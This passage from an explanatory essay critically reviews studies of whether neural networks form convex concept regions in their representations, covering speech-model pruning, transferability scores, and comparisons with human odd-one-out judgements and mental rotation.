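The scores don't reliably rank the domains, because they also depend on the number of classes and the number of data points per class. With 1,000 classes, a path can pass through many more wrong classes than with four. The number of data points per class determines how long the paths are and how well the graph follows the shape of the data. The normalisation formula corrects only for the number of classes. So although the image network had the lowest scores, its concepts are not necessarily less convex than those of the motion network.

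Scoring higher than random labels is only weak evidence of convexity. A network usually gives similar inputs similar representations and similar answers, so neighbouring points often share a label whether or not the regions are convex. The high scores in the earlier layers of pretrained networks are more interesting, because those layers had not yet been trained on the labels. As with the EEG networks, a comparison with untrained networks would show how much training contributes to these scores.

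### Whose concepts are these?

Tětková and colleagues defined the regions by the model's own labels because they wanted to study how the model makes decisions. The "cat" region therefore consists of images the model classifies as cats, some of which are not cats. The probe on the pretrained image network misclassified more than half of the photographs. Using the model's labels is reasonable, but it makes the results less informative about whether the human category forms a convex region.

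In a later study, *Convexity-based Pruning of Speech Representation Models*, Dorszewski, Tětková and Hansen (2024) used the true labels instead. They measured graph convexity in seven pretrained speech networks, using recordings of 35 words by 388 speakers. They grouped the recordings by word and, in a separate analysis, by speaker. The scores for words rose with depth in all but the wav2vec2 networks, where they peaked and then fell back to the level of the early layers. The scores for speakers generally fell with depth.

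Fine-tuning made the contrast sharper. When Dorszewski and colleagues trained the networks to recognise words, the convexity scores for words came close to 1 in the later layers and the scores for speakers dropped sharply. Training them to recognise speakers had the reverse effect. The claim that fine-tuning increases convexity therefore holds for the classes that the task requires, but fine-tuning can reduce convexity for other classes that listeners also distinguish.

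It also makes the link to Gärdenfors less direct, because his thesis concerns only natural concepts. "Cat" qualifies, but "immature granulocyte" (one of the blood-cell classes) is a specialist's term, and the four activity classes divide up a scale of energy use. If networks form convex regions for whatever they are trained to tell apart, then convexity is not a sign that a concept is natural. Measuring artificial classes such as "cats and lorries" would be a useful control, since they should have lower convexity scores if the thesis carries over to networks.

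In the supplement, Tětková and colleagues grouped 5,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes in 24 ways by applying clustering algorithms to the representations alone, without the labels. Clusters that were more convex on the graph measure tended to agree better with the ImageNet labels, with a correlation of 0.91 when agreement was measured by adjusted mutual information, a standard measure. This suggests that convexity is related to categories people recognise, although the number of clusters ranged from 10 to 100 and may have affected both convexity and agreement with the labels.

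The choice of networks also limits the result. RoBERTa dates from 2019 and I-JEPA, the newest of the five, from 2023. They are encoders, which turn an input into a representation. Chatbots generate text piece by piece and are usually far larger, and the experiments do not show whether concepts are convex in those models.

### What other groups have found

The closest independent work is on DINOv2, a self-supervised image network that divides a photograph into small patches and computes a representation for each. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each representation is a sum of several mixtures. A patch showing a rabbit might combine a mixture of typical animals, a mixture of positions in the picture and a mixture of depths. Each mixture is a weighted average of a few landmarks, or "archetypes", with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The possible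 averages of a set of landmarks fill a convex region whose corners are the outermost landmarks. The set of all sums of one point from each region is called a Minkowski sum, so the paper names its proposal the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis.

They cite Gärdenfors and the DTU work as precedents, and they suggest a mechanism. Like other transformers, DINOv2 contains "attention heads", each of which outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the patches. The network then adds the heads' outputs together, which is the kind of sum the hypothesis describes. But those vectors change from one photograph to the next, so the mechanism alone does not produce one lasting region for "rabbit".

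Fel and colleagues also found that straight lines between two patch representations quickly left the area where real data lie, while shortest paths through a neighbour graph stayed close to it. They then reconstructed patch representations from only ten archetypes per image, with less error than a sparse autoencoder, a common tool for splitting representations into many separate directions. The comparison is not quite equal, because the autoencoder used one dictionary of 32,000 directions for all images. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and say other geometries could produce the same patterns. The evidence supports the idea of concepts as regions and gives a reason to prefer the graph measure, but the researchers did not test whether whole classes are convex.

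Work on more recent language models provides similar evidence. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and colleagues (2025) represent categories as polytopes, which generalise polygons to higher dimensions, and test their theory on more than 900 WordNet concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. In *From Directions to Regions* (2026), Shafran, Ronen and colleagues describe the latent spaces of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B as collections of regions, each with a centre and its own pattern of variation. These regions captured complex structures that single directions miss, and often gave better control over the models' behaviour than sparse autoencoders did. In both studies, though, the researchers chose to describe concepts with simple convex shapes or bell-shaped clouds. The success of these descriptions makes convex regions more plausible but doesn't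 directly test whether the regions are convex.

Concepts that vary continuously may not be convex along straight lines. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), researchers gave language models sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as temperature, and found that the representations formed curves. Moving along such a curve changed the models' outputs smoothly. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also reports curved arrangements in language models. On a temperature curve, "warm" would be a bent segment. A straight line between its ends would leave the curve, but a path through neighbouring points could follow it.

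*When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict the DTU result. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large to detect offensive tweets and concluded that its classes occupy "modular, non-convex regions". They used Mapper, an algorithm that cuts the data into overlapping slices, groups similar points within each slice and links groups that share points. Each class broke up into several disconnected pieces. In about 98% or more of all pieces, the model gave at least 90% of the tweets the same label.

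However, Mapper does not test straight lines, so Rair and colleagues' study does not refute Euclidean convexity. Several separate groups of offensive tweets can lie on the same side of a flat boundary, and if the classifier's final step is linear, the softmax proof guarantees that the region it assigns to each class is convex. Their finding is better described as disconnected data, which is also how the DTU team explains the low graph scores of its pretrained text network. The number of pieces also depends on Mapper's settings. Rair and colleagues used 40 slices, and with more than 50 the graphs became overly fragmented. Still, the study is a good reason not to picture each class as a single cluster.

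Clearer evidence of non-convex regions comes from the network's input, the pixels. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) tested six ImageNet classifiers. For each of the 1,000 classes, they took four images that the classifier gave the same label and joined them in a loop of images that kept the label. They then tried to fill the loop with a surface of images that also kept it, and succeeded in all 6,000 cases. This suggests that the regions have no holes, at least at the resolution tested. The result alone doesn't show whether the regions are convex, because a shape without holes, such as a horseshoe, can still be non-convex.

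But the procedure begins by blending the four images in varying proportions. If a class's region were convex, every blend would keep the label. This happened for only 6.5% of the classes in the worst network and 41.5% in the best. Swaminathan and Akgün warn that these percentages do not measure how convex a region is overall. Still, a single blend with the wrong label proves that a region is not convex, so most classes in each of the six networks have non-convex regions in pixel space. This is compatible with the DTU finding that convexity generally rises with depth, since a network could start with non-convex regions and make them more convex layer by layer.

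In the same study, Swaminathan and Akgün also compared trained networks with randomly initialised ones on a smaller set of images, the kind of control that the DTU experiments could use. On average, 82% of the sampled blends kept the label in the trained networks, compared with 7% in the random ones. They had to adjust the random networks first because those networks put almost every image in the same class, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. But the large gap makes it more likely that training contributes to the shape of decision regions, at least in pixel space.

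## Does convexity predict learning, and does it match human judgement?

In 2025, Hansen and Tětková also concluded from their convexity results that convexity can predict how well a network will learn a new task and that it makes networks more like people. Their group has tested versions of both claims.

### Which classes will a network learn well?

Tětková and colleagues compared each class's convexity in the pretrained network with its recall after fine-tuning, meaning the share of the class's examples that the fine-tuned network recognises. Across classes from all five kinds of data, the correlation with recall was 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity.

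These correlations are weak. With a correlation of 0.22, for two classes picked at random, the network ends up better at the one with the higher graph convexity score about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This assumes that the convexity scores and the network's performance on each class both roughly follow bell curves.

For the journal version, the team fitted a straight line to predict recall from graph convexity. The *Supplementary Materials* report how much of the variance in recall the line explains.

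| Data | Classes | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 | 7.2% |
| Speech | 10 | 0.8% |
| Text | 20 | 12.1% |
| Motion sensors | 4 | 69.0% |
| Blood cells | 8 | 18.3% |
| All five together (with only 50 image classes) | 92 | 26.8% |

The 69% for motion sensors is based on four data points, and four pairs of unrelated numbers would fit a line at least that well about one time in six. The speech figure is also uninformative, because the fine-tuned network recognised 99.9% of the recordings, which left hardly any differences in recall to predict. The image figure is the most reliable because it covers 1,000 classes, and it shows a real but small relationship.

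The combined figure of 27% is higher than the figure for any single kind of data except motion. Pooling the data may partly explain this. Speech has higher convexity scores than images, partly because it has fewer classes, and it also has higher recall. A line fitted to both together would slope upwards even if convexity and recall were unrelated within each.

For the image classes, convexity predicted accuracy after fine-tuning better than intrinsic dimension, which is the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe a class's representations. Convexity had a correlation of 0.27 with that accuracy, while none of the team's three estimates of intrinsic dimension had a correlation above 0.09. A stronger test would compare convexity with the probe's accuracy on each class before fine-tuning, because a class that the probe already recognises well may be both more convex and easier to learn.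 The team already had to train the probe to find the decision regions, but neither the preprint nor the supplement makes this comparison.

The preprint also presents the correlation as a test of Gärdenfors' idea that convexity helps people learn from few examples. But the networks had plenty of examples. The speech network, for instance, learned ten digits from about 24,000 recordings.

### Which network should an engineer choose?

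In July 2025, Hansen told Jensen that if "cat" already forms a convex region, the machine is more likely to learn to identify cats accurately later. This is a claim about classes, and the image data support a weak version of it.

In October he went further, telling Busch that measuring convexity before spending weeks or months on training would be "a way of knowing which models are best prepared for the job". Tětková said that pretrained networks with more convexity are more ready for fine-tuning. According to Busch's article, more convex networks "almost always" did better after fine-tuning on small labelled datasets.

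The correlations can't support these claims about competing networks, because the team used only one network for each kind of data. A network may learn its more convex classes better than its less convex ones and still do worse on all of them than another network with lower convexity scores.

To test the stronger claim, a researcher could take many pretrained networks, rank them by convexity on a new task, then fine-tune them all and check whether the ranking matched their performance. Other researchers already test scores this way. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, examined six such scores on a standard set of eleven image networks. They compared each predicted ranking with the true one using a version of Kendall's tau that gives more weight to pairs that include a top network. It is 1 if every pair is in the right order and negative if most,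 by weight, are in the wrong order.

The best score averaged 0.57, while a fixed list that ranked networks roughly from largest to smallest, whatever the task, averaged 0.91. A score can therefore look useful just because it favours large networks. When Singh and colleagues removed the largest versions, every score fell below 0.6 on all but two datasets. A fair test of convexity would compare networks of similar size and include a fixed list as a baseline.

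There is some reason to think convexity could do well. Earlier the same year, *Occam's model* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) proposed two scores that improved Kendall's tau by up to 32% over existing ones. One depends on how often a point's neighbours in latent space belong to other classes, which is close to what graph convexity measures.

### How many layers are worth keeping?

Convexity has been more useful in practice within a single network. In a 2024 study of speech networks, Dorszewski and colleagues used it to decide how many layers to keep. They found the layer at which the graph convexity of the relevant classes peaked or stopped rising noticeably, deleted all the later layers and fine-tuned the remaining ones. Speakers form their most convex regions early in the network, so recognising speakers required far fewer layers than recognising words.

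| | Recognising words | Recognising speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Layers kept in the smaller networks | 8 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Layers kept in the larger networks | 15 of 24 | 4 of 24 |
| Parameters removed | 22% or 32% | 67% or 76% |
| Average change in training time | −23% | −48% |
| Average change in running time | −26% | −59% |
| Average change in accuracy | −0.25% | +1.2% |

The accuracy figure for speakers leaves out one large network, whose accuracy rose from 69.6% to 96.4% when it was shortened. The full version had probably not trained properly.

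These are large savings with almost no loss in performance. To check the choice of layer, the team also cut the four smaller networks after every second layer and fine-tuned them to recognise words. Keeping eight layers worked best for three of the networks, and keeping ten was slightly better for the fourth. But even with only four or six layers, the networks still recognised 96 to 98% of the words, so the exact choice mattered little and a cruder rule might have worked nearly as well.

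A higher learning rate could also explain the gain on speakers. Dorszewski and colleagues used one for the shortened networks, so training changed them in larger steps than it changed the full networks.

### The odd one out

*Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) compared convexity with human judgements of similarity, which neither the learning experiments nor the pruning study had involved. Hansen is a co-author, as is Lorenz Linhardt of the Technical University of Berlin.

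They used a task in which people see three pictures and choose the one least like the others. In one example from *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), the pictures show a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, and both people and networks choose the cake. In another, the pictures show a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people choose the starfish, but most image networks choose the cat because they rely more on background colour and texture.

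The pictures come from THINGS, a collection of more than 26,000 images of 1,854 kinds of object, for which researchers have gathered over 4.7 million human choices. To get a network's choice, Dorszewski and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the representations of each pair of images. The image outside the most similar pair is the odd one out. The right answers come from people, unlike in the group's knowledge-graph test, so a network's odd-one-out accuracy is how often it makes the same choice as people. Guessing would give 33%, and the most we can expect from a network is about 67%, because people agree with each other only that often.

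A network's concept regions can be convex without matching human judgement. For example, a network could sort apples, lemons, cars and aeroplanes into four separate clusters but place the apples beside the cars and the lemons beside the aeroplanes. All four regions could be convex, yet given an apple, a lemon and a car, the network would pick the lemon as the odd one out, whereas most people would pick the car.

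The team tested twelve vision transformers from three families, ViT, BEiT and data2vec. Each family had a base size with 12 layers and a large size with 24, and each size had a pretrained and a fine-tuned version. ViT's pretraining used labels, while BEiT and data2vec learned to fill in hidden parts of images. The team measured graph convexity for 27 broad object categories, using the true labels and 100 images per category.

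Agreement with people peaked around the middle layers. In the pretrained networks, odd-one-out accuracy was 41–45% halfway through the network and 34–42% in the last layer, where both sizes of ViT were barely above chance.

In the first half of the networks' layers, the correlation between convexity and odd-one-out accuracy was 0.91. In the second half, it was 0.40 for the pretrained networks and −0.54 for the fine-tuned ones, where higher convexity went with less agreement with people.

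The 0.91 correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. Both quantities rise with depth in the early layers, so they would correlate even if they were otherwise unrelated. The data points are also not independent, because each is one layer of a network and each layer builds on the one before. The first-half correlation is based on twelve networks, and each second-half correlation on only six, from three families.

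Comparing networks gives a different result. Across the last layers of the six pretrained networks, the published scores for convexity and for agreement with human judgement have a correlation of about −0.03, so the more convex networks did not match human judgement better.

### Changing one property at a time

To test more directly whether the two properties are connected, the team changed each in turn and observed the effect on the other.

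To increase agreement with people, they applied a transformation that replaces each representation $x$ with $z = Wx + b$. It treats the probability that people pair images $i$ and $j$, leaving out $k$, as

$$p(i,j) = \frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_j}}{e^{z_i\cdot z_j}+e^{z_i\cdot z_k}+e^{z_j\cdot z_k}}$$

A program then searches for the matrix $W$ and vector $b$ that make people's choices as probable as possible, with a penalty for large values in $W$. The network itself does not change.

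The team fine-tuned the networks for image classification to increase convexity. The table shows the pretrained networks' last-layer scores and the change in percentage points after each intervention.

| Network | Accuracy before | Convexity before | Transformation: accuracy | Transformation: convexity | Fine-tuning: accuracy | Fine-tuning: convexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT base | 34.7% | 56.5% | +15.4 | +1.7 | +6.6 | +16.0 |
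| ViT large | 34.5% | 58.7% | +13.8 | −1.3 | +10.0 | +9.6 |
| BEiT base | 37.0% | 20.5% | +13.1 | +5.0 | +1.3 | +44.3 |
| BEiT large | 37.0% | 20.2% | +12.4 | +4.0 | −0.7 | +51.5 |
| data2vec base | 41.2% | 40.2% | +13.6 | +3.6 | −7.4 | +26.1 |
| data2vec large | 41.8% | 57.7% | +13.6 | +5.7 | −6.4 | +14.1 |
| Average | 37.7% | 42.3% | +13.7 | +3.1 | +0.6 | +26.9 |

The transformation raised convexity in five of the six networks, which suggests that more human-like similarities can make categories more convex. But the effect was small, averaging only 0.4 points in the middle layers. When the researchers transformed the last layer of the fine-tuned networks, accuracy rose by 14.1 points on average while convexity fell by 2.5.

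These results concern only graph convexity, because a transformation of this kind, if invertible, leaves Euclidean convexity unchanged.

The clearer result comes from fine-tuning, which raised convexity in all six networks, by 27 points on average, but hardly changed their average agreement with people. ViT came closer to human judgements, data2vec moved further away, and BEiT stayed about the same. A likely reason agreement did not rise with convexity is that training rewards a classifier only for keeping its classes apart, not for placing cats nearer to lions than to lorries. Fine-tuning changes much else in a network, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of convexity, but it does show that a network can become much more convex without becoming more human-like on this task.

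The same numbers are a reason for caution when using convexity to choose a network. BEiT large had the lowest convexity score before fine-tuning, but it later formed convex regions and ended at 71.7%, level with data2vec large, which began far ahead.

Hansen and Tětková were more confident in public later in 2025. Hansen told Busch that the pervasiveness of convexity was a strong signal that models are "learning in ways that mirror human cognition". Tětková told Jensen that the findings bring us closer to machines that "think" in ways more "aligned with our own". The odd-one-out study, published that January, supports the more modest claim that convexity and human-like similarity sometimes rise together, but that either can rise while the other falls.

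Even when a network makes the same choice as people, it may do so for different reasons. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for the properties, or dimensions, that best explain odd-one-out choices on THINGS. They needed 68 dimensions for people and 70 for VGG-16, an older image network. Most of the human dimensions concerned what things are or what they are for, such as food or technology. The network's dimensions more often concerned appearance, such as "round" or "green", or mixed the two. Four other networks showed the same tendency. People might group a lemon with a banana because both are fruit, while a network might do so because both are yellow, and odd-one-out accuracy alone wouldn't reveal the difference.

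### Turning objects in the mind

Recognising an object often means ignoring which way it faces, but people can also pay attention to its orientation. In 1971, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of pictures of block figures and asked whether each pair showed the same figure from different angles or a figure and its mirror image. People took longer to answer when the angle between the views was larger, as if they were turning the figure in their minds.

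Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues, including Tětková and Hansen, tested four families of vision transformer in three sizes on mental rotation problems (*Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, 2025, for ICASSP 2026). They created seven sets of 20,000 image pairs showing block figures, written words and symbols, or fruit on a table. They trained a small probe on each layer to tell a rotated object from a mirrored one.

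Networks trained without class labels (CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3) generally did better than ViT, which learned from labels. Mason and colleagues suggest that training with labels rewards a network for discarding an object's orientation, because the label is the same whichever way the object faces. This can't be the full explanation, because a fifth type of network, which learned without labels by reconstructing hidden parts of images, failed at every layer.

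Middle layers usually did better than the last layer, as in the odd-one-out study. When the block figures could rotate freely in three dimensions, only the largest DINOv3 model succeeded, and only around layers 18 and 19. Researchers who examine only a network's final layer could therefore miss abilities present in earlier layers.

Accuracy fell as the rotations grew larger, which Mason and colleagues liken to people's longer reaction times. The comparison is loose because no people took part in the new study and accuracy is not the same as speed. A larger rotation also changes more of the picture and hides more of the object, which would make the problem harder for almost any method. The result shows that similar cases are difficult for people and networks, but not that networks rotate objects in steps as people seem to.

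When the researchers rotated one block figure a full 360 degrees, its representations in a later layer of DINOv2 and DINOv3 formed a ring in a two-dimensional projection. Like the temperature curves in language models, the ring is not convex in the Euclidean sense, because straight lines between its points leave the ring.

### Teaching networks human similarities

Since the DTU experiment, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues have tried to bring networks closer to human judgements by changing the networks themselves instead of only transforming their representations (*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, 2025). THINGS has human choices for too few images to retrain a large network safely, because the network would memorise them and lose other skills. They therefore used the choices to train a small addition to an existing network, and the extended network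 matched human choices 61.7% of the time. They then used this "teacher" to simulate millions of human choices for a much larger set of images, and fine-tuned other networks on those.

The researchers tested the fine-tuned networks on new human judgements. On triplets of very different things, the networks agreed with people between 36% and 57% of the time before fine-tuning and between 66% and 69% afterwards. Individual people agree with each other only 62% of the time, but the networks could exceed this because the correct answer was the majority's choice. The networks also became more uncertain on triplets that people took longer to answer.

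The fine-tuned networks improved at other tasks too. They did better in 32 of 40 comparisons at learning classes from a single labelled example each. They were also more accurate, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them.

This is stronger evidence that human-like similarities are useful to a network than the DTU studies provide, but we can't tell from it whether convexity plays any part in the improvement. Measuring the networks' convexity before and after this training would be a good way to find out, especially since they also became better at learning from single examples, an advantage Gärdenfors attributes to convex concepts.
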